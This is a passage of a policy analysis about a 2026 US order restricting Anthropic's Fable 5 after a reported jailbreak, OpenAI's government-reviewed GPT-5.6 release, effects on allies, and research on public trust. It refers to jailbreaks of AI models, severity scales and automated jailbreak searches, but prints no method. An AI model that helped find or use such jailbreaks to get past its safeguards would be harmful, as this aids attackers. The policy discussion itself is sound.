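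Anthropic has also become more open about jailbreaks. It invited security researchers to report hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws to companies. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began to develop a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Quartz (2026) listed the scale's four measures: how much capability a jailbreak adds, how broad that capability is, how easily someone could turn the jailbreak into a weapon, and how easily others could find it.

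These are changes in behaviour, and they also serve Anthropic's interests. Reports through HackerOne go to Anthropic first, and an agreed scale would make it harder for officials to treat a narrow jailbreak as an emergency. If officials adopted such a scale, *r* would be lower for minor flaws, and other developers would have less reason to hide them.

Nobody can count the flaws that developers hide, but CAISI could get closer to a count by recording what share of the serious flaws found by its testers had already appeared in the developer's reports. If that share fell, the developer would probably be reporting less or searching less thoroughly.

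Security specialists worried instead that developers would remove abilities that defenders rely on. Axios reported this four days after the order, along with Katie Moussouris's view that any fix would make Fable 5 less useful to defenders. She was at least partly right, since the new classifier blocked more harmless programming requests. But two weeks after the order, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presented the company's "most capable model yet for cybersecurity". OpenAI had presumably done most of that model's training before June, so models that developers began later would be a better test.

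### GPT-5.6 and informal clearance

The clearest change in a developer's behaviour is OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6. The White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to begin with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the government's first such request before a launch. Howard Lutnick, who had signed the order against Anthropic, spoke to OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman on 24 June. According to The Decoder, Lutnick warned the company not to go ahead without agreement from more agencies.

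The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*). OpenAI submitted names and the government gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). In public, OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary and said it had told the government about its partners' participation. But in a memo to staff, quoted by The Information, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

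CAISI tested the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI then released the model to the public on 9 July. A source told Axios that the government had given OpenAI the green light, but a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)). *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself said it had received a green light. The official may be right about the law, but a company that waits for an answer from officials who can restrict its product is in practice asking for permission.

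It is harder to say whether the order against Anthropic caused this. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order was already having its "intended effect" and that OpenAI certainly took note of what had happened to its rival. The think tank inferred this mainly from the timing, though it is plausible. According to the Axios source, OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before that order, and the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. The executive order of 2 June had already asked agencies to set up voluntary reviews, and Anthropic had restricted its own Mythos model to selected partners in April.

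OpenAI would therefore probably have consulted officials anyway. The June order most likely made their request harder to refuse. Altman had planned an open launch and publicly called the change "bad news", but he told staff that a limited release was the best path to a wide one.

OpenAI's public launch came 13 days after its preview, and its customers lost no product they were already using. Anthropic lost Fable 5 three days after launching it and did not get it back for 19 days. To other developers comparing the two cases, asking the government first looks less disruptive, even if the law does not require it. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was creating "a backdoor licensing regime". A developer would struggle to appeal against a refusal when officials deny that they give permission at all.

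Developers have yielded to informal pressure in other cases too. Jacob Mchangama writes that Google disabled consumer access to its Gemma model the day after Senator Marsha Blackburn told one of its executives to shut it down. Gemma had invented defamatory stories about her, so Google also had its own reason to act.

### Government contracts

TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April by four trade associations, supported Anthropic's challenge to its exclusion by the Pentagon. The brief predicted that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government was worth the risk, but it named no company that had stopped selling. Washington Technology's *Vendors struggle to navigate the Anthropic ban's fallout* (2026) similarly described anxious suppliers who wanted clearer contract requirements.

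On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer had given contractors 180 days to certify compliance with the exclusion, but the associations reported that contracting officers wanted action within days or weeks. They also said that some members were already paying to rebuild their products, that members expected replacing Claude to take at least six months in some cases, and that members often could not tell which code Claude had helped to write.

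These costs come from complying with the exclusion. A contractor that pays to rebuild its product so that it can keep selling to the Pentagon is choosing to stay in government work, so the costs aren't evidence that companies are leaving.

The exclusion would have a wider effect if companies also dropped Claude from work it does not cover. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer at McCarter, told Politico that many of his clients were removing Anthropic from their systems. Because of Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic, some may have removed more than the law required.

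OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon to supply AI for classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. Excluding one supplier gives its rivals a chance to win the business, which may matter more to them than the fear of being excluded next.

### Criticism of officials

The most direct evidence of chilled speech comes from anonymous sources. In June, industry representatives told Politico that companies feared that pressing the White House for clarity could bring export controls or other retaliation. One adviser who works with major developers said it felt like they were "walking on eggshells", as The Next Web (2026) relayed. If these accounts are accurate, companies had already begun to hold back on this subject. But the accounts come from few people, and their anonymity may not itself reflect fear, since anonymity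 is common in Washington.

Silence can have other causes. Semafor's *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* reported that one investor feared making tensions with the administration worse, while another said Anthropic had asked them to say nothing. ARY News' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* reported that some investors were contacting officials privately, so they were still trying to influence the government.

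Public criticism grew bolder over the following months. In March, groups representing companies such as Google and Apple objected to the supply chain risk label, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026). One industry letter avoided naming Anthropic. By late April, after Judge Lin's first ruling for Anthropic, the four associations were calling the Pentagon's reasons a pretext and supporting the company's claim of retaliation. In June, more than a hundred executives, including some from Google, Adobe and Zoom, asked the government to lift the new restrictions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Their request was apparently the open letter that Alex Stamos organised.

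Most of that criticism came from groups, which spread the risk among their members. Fear may therefore change who criticises the government before it reduces the amount of criticism. OpenAI spoke for itself, but only mildly, saying that the preview process should not become the "long-term default". Individuals can face personal attacks. Axios reported that the administration cast Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" after she reviewed Amazon's findings for Anthropic.

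*We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) argued that the lack of clear limits on the government's power to punish AI companies puts protected expression at risk. This risk is a reason to expect self-censorship. The Politico interviews suggest that some has occurred, but the briefs and letters show that it was far from widespread.

### The case that the threat worked

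Officials can reasonably see the same events as a success. A developer earns money while its model is on sale and may bear little of the harm if criminals misuse it, so a polite request may not be enough. On the government's account, Anthropic dismissed a warning, lost its models, and then built a better safeguard. CAISI verified that the safeguard worked against the reported technique, according to Techopedia. OpenAI showed its next model to officials before launching it. Altman said the company made "many changes" during those talks, and that government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

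The case is strongest for Anthropic, which repaired the fault and promised closer cooperation while under the order. It is weaker for OpenAI because Altman did not describe the changes. OpenAI had also used the equivalent of 700,000 hours on a single AI chip to search for jailbreaks automatically, and had tested its safeguards for several weeks before the preview. Some of that work probably began before the order. If CAISI's tests led OpenAI to repair a serious flaw, publishing an outline of the repair would provide good evidence for the government.

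Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, made the threat explicit in October. He agreed in an interview that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and said that Anthropic became subject to them within two hours of refusing to pull back a jailbroken model (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). The letter arrived more than four hours after the government's 1 p.m. call, so his account is accurate only if Anthropic gave its final refusal in mid-afternoon.

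Michael's account should reassure honest developers, because it ties the punishment to a refusal they can avoid. His broader warning was less precise. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* summarised it as a vow to use a range of executive tools against companies that do not cooperate. A developer cannot tell whether disputing how serious a flaw is, or rejecting a contract term, would count as failing to cooperate.

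Michael is also a vice chair of the White House's new AI task force, where he is responsible for how developers report incidents. A company reporting a flaw would therefore deal with an official who has threatened export controls, so it has reason to assume a higher *r*. American aviation addresses a similar problem by having pilots send confidential safety reports to NASA, which cannot punish them. Officials could also reserve shutdowns for companies that hide a serious flaw or refuse to fix it. That would lower *r* for an honest report without reducing the penalty for concealment.

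## Estimating the effect on allied countries

An American developer can lower its risk of a shutdown by showing officials its model early or repairing faults quickly, but a Danish water company that uses the model to check its software can't do either. The utility depends on a service that a single company runs under another country's laws. Lutnick's letter restricted Danish engineers as much as Russian ones.

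### How much allies lost in June

Ten days before the order, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare, would join the programme. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Some new members may not have received the model by 12 June, because each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. But the ban covered cyber defenders from international partners, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) pointed out.

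ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was close to getting access before the order. Anthropic was in talks with the agency only days earlier, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). ENISA did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September. The order lasted 18 days, so it probably explains only part of that delay.

The economic damage was probably small. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), published a week into the ban, argued that most European businesses did not need the most capable models and could still use GPT-5.5. European public services had not yet built much on American models.

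Defenders in allied countries could also replace some of what they had lost, but only by turning to OpenAI, another American company that the same officials could restrict. On 22 June OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work, and said it had expanded its partnerships in the EU and seven countries, including Canada, Japan and South Korea. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that the updated model scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5.

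Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, feared that frequent bans would leave British technology companies behind their American rivals. At first, Anthropic switched the models off for Americans too, so British companies were at no disadvantage. They began to fall behind on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed a list of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again.

### What allied governments said and did

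Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, had his officials lobby the White House for an exemption in the days after the order. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, and US officials indicated that they would more likely lift the controls for everyone at once. An official told the New York Post that exempting any country, even a close ally, would be "completely illogical" (reposted by Awesome Capital as *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models*, 2026).

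The official's argument is reasonable for whole countries, since Anthropic could not reliably check who was British. It is weaker for the vetted foreign organisations that used Mythos. They already had a model with fewer safeguards, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 gave them little they lacked. Officials distrusted Anthropic's vetting after the dispute over the South Korean firm, but they could have approved a short list of allied agencies themselves, as they did for American organisations two weeks later.

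**Canada** reacted mildly. "Nobody's done anything wrong in this situation," Prime Minister Mark Carney told reporters on 14 June, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). He thought it would be a mistake to accept the situation and fail to diversify. After the controls ended, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) wrote that Canada still had no guarantee of access to models it needed for cybersecurity.

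G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Andrea Renda, of the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune (2026) that the six members other than the United States were "quite annoyed and upset". In public, President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that US officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026).

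G7 leaders discussed letting "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use restricted American models (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026). The order directly caused those talks, which produced no binding commitments. Macron said that democracies would build a platform for common AI standards and that ministers would meet in September to finalise it (*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, 2026). Such cooperation was already under way, since G7 digital ministers had agreed commitments on AI safety on 29 May (G7, 2026).

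The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) called on all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions" in a passage on energy and commodities, so the phrase is not evidence that the leaders jointly criticised the order. On AI, the leaders asked an existing group of cyber experts to share more information about frontier models.

**The European Union**, which has had its own powers to restrict or withdraw such models since August, negotiated with the White House in June. In the last full week of June, while the controls were still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals. On 1 July a Commission spokesman said that the EU hoped to intensify talks with Anthropic about Mythos and had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. *Trump puts allies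 on notice* (Axios, 2026) also quoted Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the **United Arab Emirates**, who wanted strategic partners to help set such controls "rather than having something that gets imposed".

### Domestic AI and Chinese models

Many governments already wanted "AI sovereignty", meaning control over the AI their countries rely on. The European Commission had announced a package of laws and investment to achieve it earlier in June. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) cites a count of some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects.

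The order gave these plans more political support. In France it united the centrist Gabriel Attal and the far-right leader Jordan Bardella in calling for AI sovereignty. It is harder to show that the order increased funding. Bitter (2026) argued in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that it accelerated an existing move towards independence, and gave the EU's InvestAI and France's PROQCIMA as examples. But InvestAI dates from February 2025, and PROQCIMA is a quantum computing programme that began in 2024. Macron's promise at Evian of more funding for French AI is better evidence, because he presented it as insurance in case international cooperation failed. Catching up would be very expensive. AI Frontiers noted that Meta planned to invest $125 billion this year, more than Germany's defence budget, and still trailed OpenAI and Anthropic.

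Chinese models are a cheaper alternative, and many are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run a copy. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, described three announcements that followed the order:

- On 13 June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as available across borders.
- A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen.
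- The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

Graylin and Rosenwasser thought none of this was a coincidence. They may be right about the advertising, but a model like GLM-5.2 takes longer than a day to build. They also reported that Chinese open-weight models had grown from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different models, to about 61% of usage among its top models. That growth began in late 2024, so the order can't have caused much of it. A sharp rise after June, or a government contract that moved from an American supplier to a Chinese model, would be better evidence that the order had an effect.

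An ally that switches gives up some capability. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. As the gap narrows, a model that no foreign government can switch off becomes more attractive. David Sacks, who had defended the June order, seemed to share some of this concern in July, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 matched or beat Fable 5 on at least one benchmark. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026), he wrote that other countries "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down".

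Kerry expected the distrust to outlast the order. He was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked files on American surveillance. President Obama told Americans that one of the programmes did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. The administration later released more information and added safeguards for foreigners, but the EU's highest court still struck down two agreements on sending data to the United States. Comparing the order to the Snowden affair probably overstates the likely damage, because the surveillance had gone on in secret for years, while Anthropic announced the June order within hours and the order ended in under three weeks. However, Lutnick also distinguished between Americans and everyone else, as Obama had.

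### The effect on joint export controls

Export controls work best when every major supplier applies them. If the United States stops selling a chipmaking machine to China but a Dutch or Japanese company sells a similar one, the control achieves little. When an ally copies an American control, its own companies lose sales, and its decision often rests partly on American intelligence that it cannot check.

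The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the June order discredited export controls, because rules that look arbitrary encourage "selective compliance". CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic relations, thought allies had learned that the United States could cut off access to AI on its own and "without meaningful recourse". Graylin and Rosenwasser added that such measures push other countries towards Chinese models, which American controls cannot restrict.

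This is plausible, but none of the three named a government that had refused to join a control because of the order. European governments joined Pax Silica while the order was in force, but they may have signed mainly to keep access to American technology. A better test will come when Washington next asks the Netherlands or Japan for a costly restriction. They will either accept its account of the danger or demand more evidence than before.

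Allies also have reason to want a supplier state that will stop a dangerous model. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, pointed out that nobody can "un-export" a capability once it has spread. At Evian, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly, and added that "our financial systems are interconnected". Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe was better off without the two models because their safeguards were inadequate. A government that withdraws one of its own industry's leading products also gives allies some evidence that its warnings are serious, which could make them more willing to join the next control.

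That argument supports a complete withdrawal better than it supports the order Lutnick signed. Under the order, a criminal in Ohio could have kept using Fable 5 to attack a hospital in Lyon, while the hospital's security staff could not have used it for defence. Allies got fuller protection only because Anthropic switched the models off everywhere. If officials wanted a complete withdrawal, saying so publicly would have given allies a better reason to accept the order.

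### Sharing models with British testers

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* noted that the voluntary review President Trump ordered on 2 June puts American agencies ahead of every other partner. The review does not forbid developers to share their models with foreign governments' testers, but officials have discouraged them from doing so.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute. The Financial Times reported that this had never happened before with a major model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's cyber office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants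 US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month, which fits such a policy only if American agencies had already reviewed it.

The administration then reversed its decision. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, although the institute had already missed Mythos 5.1 by the time Politico broke the story. They also noted that the institute has no legal power to require companies to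 share models. Its access therefore depends on developers' goodwill and on American officials not objecting.

The United States has a reasonable case for testing first when a model could break into government systems, because each extra tester adds to the risk of a leak. But delay can also hurt Americans, because any fault that CAISI missed stays in place for longer if the better-funded British institute tests late. The British institute was the only non-American body allowed to judge the safety of Mythos in April, and it published its evaluation within a week, as CEPA noted. The two bodies could instead test at the same time and agree to publish nothing until American agencies have repaired their systems.

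### What early consultation would have required

A government can consult allies before issuing an order without giving them a veto. The table gives estimates of the work required for three kinds of consultation, based on assumed staff numbers.

| Kind of consultation | People | Time | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One US official telephones the six other G7 governments and the European Commission for 20 minutes each | 8 | 2 hours 20 minutes | About 5 hours |
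| Four British testers try the jailbreak on Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and two US officials spend two hours each sending the report and reading the results | 6 | A working day | 36 hours |
| Three people from each of the eight parties prepare for two hours and meet for two | 24 | 4 hours | 96 hours |

Together these come to about 137 hours, or three and a half weeks of one person's work.

The British test could have finished before the US government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. If officials had sent Amazon's report to London on Thursday evening, testers could have started at 8 a.m. British time on Friday, worked for eight hours and replied by 11 a.m. in Washington. Eight hours is a plausible estimate because the institute had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards. But officials may have had only Jassy's spoken warning on Thursday evening, in which case the test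 would have started later.

Officials could have telephoned allies in the four hours between the call to Anthropic and Lutnick's letter, although it was already 2 a.m. in Tokyo. They could have warned allies without describing the jailbreak, so only the four testers would have needed to know the method. The joint discussion could have waited until the G7 leaders met in Evian on Monday, after the order had taken effect.

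## Estimating the effect on public trust

An allied government can ask Washington for its evidence, but most citizens have to rely on the news. An order against an AI developer might make them trust their government more, because it acted against a danger, or less, because it acted in secret. Giving the developer notice, reasons and a hearing would help keep public trust only if people care how a government decides as well as what it decides. Psychologists and political scientists have studied this for decades, and their results conflict.

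### Fair procedures and favourable outcomes

The American psychologist Tom Tyler did much to show that ordinary people care about procedure. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone and questioned 804 of them again a year later. People who saw the police and courts as legitimate reported breaking fewer everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering. People who had dealt with the police or courts judged those institutions more by how fairly officials had treated them than by whether they had won.

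Interviews like these can't easily separate cause from effect, since a driver who escapes a speeding ticket may call the officer fair for that reason alone. Esaiasson and colleagues (2019), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, therefore ran 27 experimental comparisons in Sweden, mostly with high school students. Some students imagined that their municipality had decided whether to ban religious symbols in schools, and the researchers randomly varied who had made the decision. In other experiments, whole classes received the equivalent of about $290 to spend on a party or give to charity.

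The students said how fair the process had been and how willing they were to accept the result. Getting the outcome they wanted generally affected their acceptance at least twice as much as the procedure did. The researchers then asked 1,001 Swedish adults about a local ban on begging, a live political issue at the time. Getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance by about two and a half points on the seven-point scale. Holding a referendum instead of leaving the decision to the local council raised it by about a seventh of a point, a difference that could have been due to chance.

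People who got their way also thought the process had been fairer, whichever process was used. In the begging experiment, the outcome affected perceived fairness about twice as much as the procedure did. Some of the link between perceived fairness and approval in earlier research may therefore come from people rating a process as fairer because they liked its outcome.

One of the Swedish experiments tested something like the hearing that Anthropic did not get. Experts decided how to spend a class's money, and only some classes could discuss the merits first. The discussion made the process seem fairer, by 17% of the scale, but raised acceptance by less than 2%. With only 118 students, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Open interference had a larger effect on acceptance, which was about 14% of the scale lower when the experimenters forced a second vote to help the option that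 had lost the first. A government order that looks rigged may reduce acceptance more than one that leaves out a step.

Despite these results, hearings may still be worthwhile, even for a government that cares only about its reputation. Esaiasson and colleagues compared referendums, elected councils and experts, which are all normal in a democracy, and did not test a secret order. They also accepted that fair procedures may build trust over many decisions even if they add little in any single case. Tyler studied people who had their own cases before the police or courts, so his findings may apply better to a developer's staff and customers than to people who read about the order in the news.

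### Presidents who act alone

Reeves and Rogowski's *Unilateral powers, public opinion, and the presidency* found, in four national surveys, that few Americans support presidential powers to act without Congress, and that this support changed little over time. Their 2018 paper, *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action*, tested whether this attitude affects how people judge a particular policy. It described three invented presidential candidates to about 1,700 US adults, without naming a party. One candidate wanted to allow medical marijuana in veterans' hospitals, another to give corporations tax breaks, and the third to send troops to Eastern Europe.

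Some respondents read that the candidate would work with Congress to pass a bill. Others read that he would "act without Congress and use the powers of the presidency". Acting alone reduced support for the marijuana candidate by 12 percentage points and for the tax candidate by 9. Support for the troops candidate fell by 3 points, which could have been chance. Respondents who read that the candidate would act alone were also 16 to 22 points less likely to think he respected the rule of law than those who read nothing about how he would act.

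The penalty was largest among people who agreed with the policy. If that holds for AI, officials can't assume that people who fear the technology will overlook how the government restrains it. People may also penalize a president who acts alone because Congress is deadlocked. In *Unilateral Inaction* (2022), Reeves and Rogowski found that people judged presidents more harshly for acting alone than for leaving things as they were.

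Christenson and Kriner (2016), in *Americans' partisan and policy preferences trump constitutional concerns*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion using a real president. Of respondents who read that President Obama was trying to cap student loan payments through legislation, 73% supported him, compared with 71% of those who read that he was acting alone. Neither Democrats nor Republicans cared about the method. In another experiment, telling half the respondents that Obama had acted alone because Congress was gridlocked made independents more supportive but hardly changed anyone else's support.

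Reeves and Rogowski suggested that the conflict may arise because presidents avoid acting alone when they expect the public to object. A study of what presidents actually did would then miss the cases with the largest penalty. Another possible reason is that respondents who read Obama's name simply answered as his supporters or opponents.

A later study co-written by Rogowski also found no penalty. *Executive Power in Crisis* (Lowande and Rogowski, 2021) surveyed more than 8,000 US adults on 30 March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. It asked about 11 possible emergency measures, attributing them either to an executive order by President Trump or to a law passed by Trump and Republicans in Congress. Support was no different for orders than for laws, even in the counties with the most cases, but party and ideology strongly predicted people's views. About 36% supported delaying the November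 elections, and 32% supported dissolving Congress until its members were safe.

The results can't separate the effect of the crisis from the effect of Trump's name, because the researchers did not ask the same questions in calmer times. An emergency may make people stop caring about procedure. But the experiment also named Trump, about whom nearly everyone had an opinion, and the alternative to his order was a law passed by his own party, so Democrats had little reason to prefer one to the other.

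*Mobilizing the Public Against the President* (Christenson and Kriner, 2017) reports five experiments in which objections from Congress reduced support for executive action across several policy areas. The four House members who questioned the June order came from both parties, so their letter may have lost the administration some support among people who heard of it.

### What lockdowns did to trust

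The Covid-19 lockdowns allow a more direct test of how emergency action affects trust. *The effect of COVID-19 lockdowns on political support* (Bol, Giani and colleagues, 2020) uses a survey that happened to be running in Western Europe when seven of the countries it covered locked down. It compares people who answered shortly before their country's lockdown with similar people who answered up to three weeks after it began. Trust in government was roughly an eighth of a point higher in the second group, on a scale from 0 to 4. Support for the party of the prime minister or president was about 4 percentage points higher.

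The researchers did not ask people why they trusted the government, but they inferred that citizens had understood the need for lockdowns and rewarded the governments that imposed them. Closing schools or workplaces had no such effect, so a measure may need to be dramatic before it changes people's views of the government.

Schraff argued in *Political trust during the Covid-19 pandemic* that fear explained the rise in trust better than lockdown did. In a Dutch survey from March 2020, the apparent effect of the lockdown came from a trend that had started before it. Schraff attributed this trend to people rallying around their institutions out of fear as cases rose rapidly. Bol and colleagues had tested for such an effect by adjusting for deaths and the passage of time, and neither had a clear effect. The two explanations are hard to separate because governments locked down just as cases were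 rising. If Schraff is right, a government could gain trust by announcing a frightening danger, whether or not it handled the danger well.

Such gains can fade. *From rally to reality* (Zoch and Wamsler, 2024) followed 6,501 German adults from 2017 to 2022. On a scale from 1 to 4, their average trust in nine institutions, including the government, the police and the press, rose by 0.14 in the first year of the pandemic. In the second year it was 0.09 below its earlier level. Trust in the national government and parliament lost much of its gain but stayed above its starting level.

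### Why the results differ

The researchers asked different questions at different times, and only some of them studied an emergency that people could see.

| Study | What people judged | When they answered | Visible emergency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyler | The police and courts | Up to a year after the first interview | No |
| Esaiasson and colleagues | Whether to accept one decision | Immediately after the decision | No |
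| Reeves and Rogowski | Invented candidates | Before any action | No |
| Christenson and Kriner | A real president's policies | While he was pursuing them | No |
| Lowande and Rogowski | Possible emergency measures | Several weeks into the pandemic | Yes |
| Bol and colleagues | The government and democracy | Within three weeks of a lockdown | Yes |
| Zoch and Wamsler | Nine institutions | During the first two years of the pandemic | Yes |

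Some studies measure whether people accept a decision, and others measure whether they trust the people who made it. The research on acceptance is more relevant to officials who need people to comply this week, and the research on trust is more relevant if they will need people to believe their next warning. "Trust in government" is also ambiguous, as Bol and colleagues acknowledged, because people may think of the current ministers or of the institution.

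Most of these studies measured people's first reactions. The June order lasted 18 days, so the public had no time to tire of it as Germans may have tired of Covid restrictions. A series of orders against successive models would be more comparable to those restrictions.

The lockdown results give officials little reason to expect a rally in public trust after an order like the one that made Fable 5 unavailable in June 2026. In March 2020, people could see full hospitals on television, and many knew someone who was ill. Fable 5's customers noticed its removal, but almost nobody could see the danger. Security specialists also objected within days, and a rally is more likely when prominent critics keep quiet.

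People who noticed the June order most likely judged it mainly by what they already thought of Trump and AI, and perhaps by whether they had lost a tool they used. This prediction is based on studies of other subjects, and none of them measured trust before and after an emergency measure against an AI developer.

### What Americans think about AI and who should control it

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a poll that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC published on 8 October. In it, 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow".

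Concern about the pace of AI development was widespread before the government took either action against Anthropic. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% of adults chose "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". Pew finished its interviews on 23 February, the day before Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum.

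The two polls don't show whether the events between them changed opinion, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. Among people with an opinion, the share who thought AI was moving too fast was 75% in February and 65% in the later poll, but the difference in the questions could explain that gap.

Party makes little difference on this subject. Just before the June order, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly. Views of a particular order would probably divide much more by party, because people would also be judging the president who issued it. Ortutay and Sanders reported that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

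In a Quinnipiac University poll from September, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). That figure may include people who think extinction is very unlikely but are still somewhat concerned about it.

People want the government to deal with these dangers but doubt that it can. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Yet *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* (Fox News) reports that 63% of registered voters in a January 2026 poll lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a figure that had been fairly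 steady since 2023. If Fox News repeats the question in the same words, the results will show any change more reliably than a comparison between different pollsters.

Voters disagree about who should oversee AI. In another Fox News poll, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and only 11% the president. This is weak evidence of trust in AI companies, because the industry led by only two points and a person can prefer one overseer to another without trusting either. The poll suggests more clearly that few people want the president to make these decisions alone, although the question did not mention an emergency.

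*The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, March 2026) found that trust in AI remained low. Trust in AI differs from trust in its developers, since a person may doubt a chatbot's answers but think its developer is honest about the risks.

None of these percentages measures opinion of the June order or the Pentagon dispute. People who want the whole industry to slow down do not necessarily approve of either, because they may see no point in stopping one company while its rivals carry on. An order meant to keep a model from Chinese military intelligence may also have support among people who want faster development.

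The wording of a poll question about the June order could easily decide the answer. A pollster who asks whether the government was right to keep a powerful hacking tool from foreign spies leaves out the customers and the dispute over the facts, while one who asks whether it was right to make a company withdraw a popular product without publishing any evidence leaves out the reported danger. A fairer poll would first ask whether respondents had heard of the order, then briefly give both sides' accounts before asking for an opinion.

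### A study that would measure the effect

Bol and colleagues were lucky that their survey was already running. To study the next emergency order against an AI developer, researchers need to measure trust before the order is issued and survey the same people again afterward.

The sample does not have to be enormous. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of size *d* at the usual 5% significance level, a survey that questions the same people twice needs about

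*n* = 15.7 · (1 − *r*) · *s*² / *d*²

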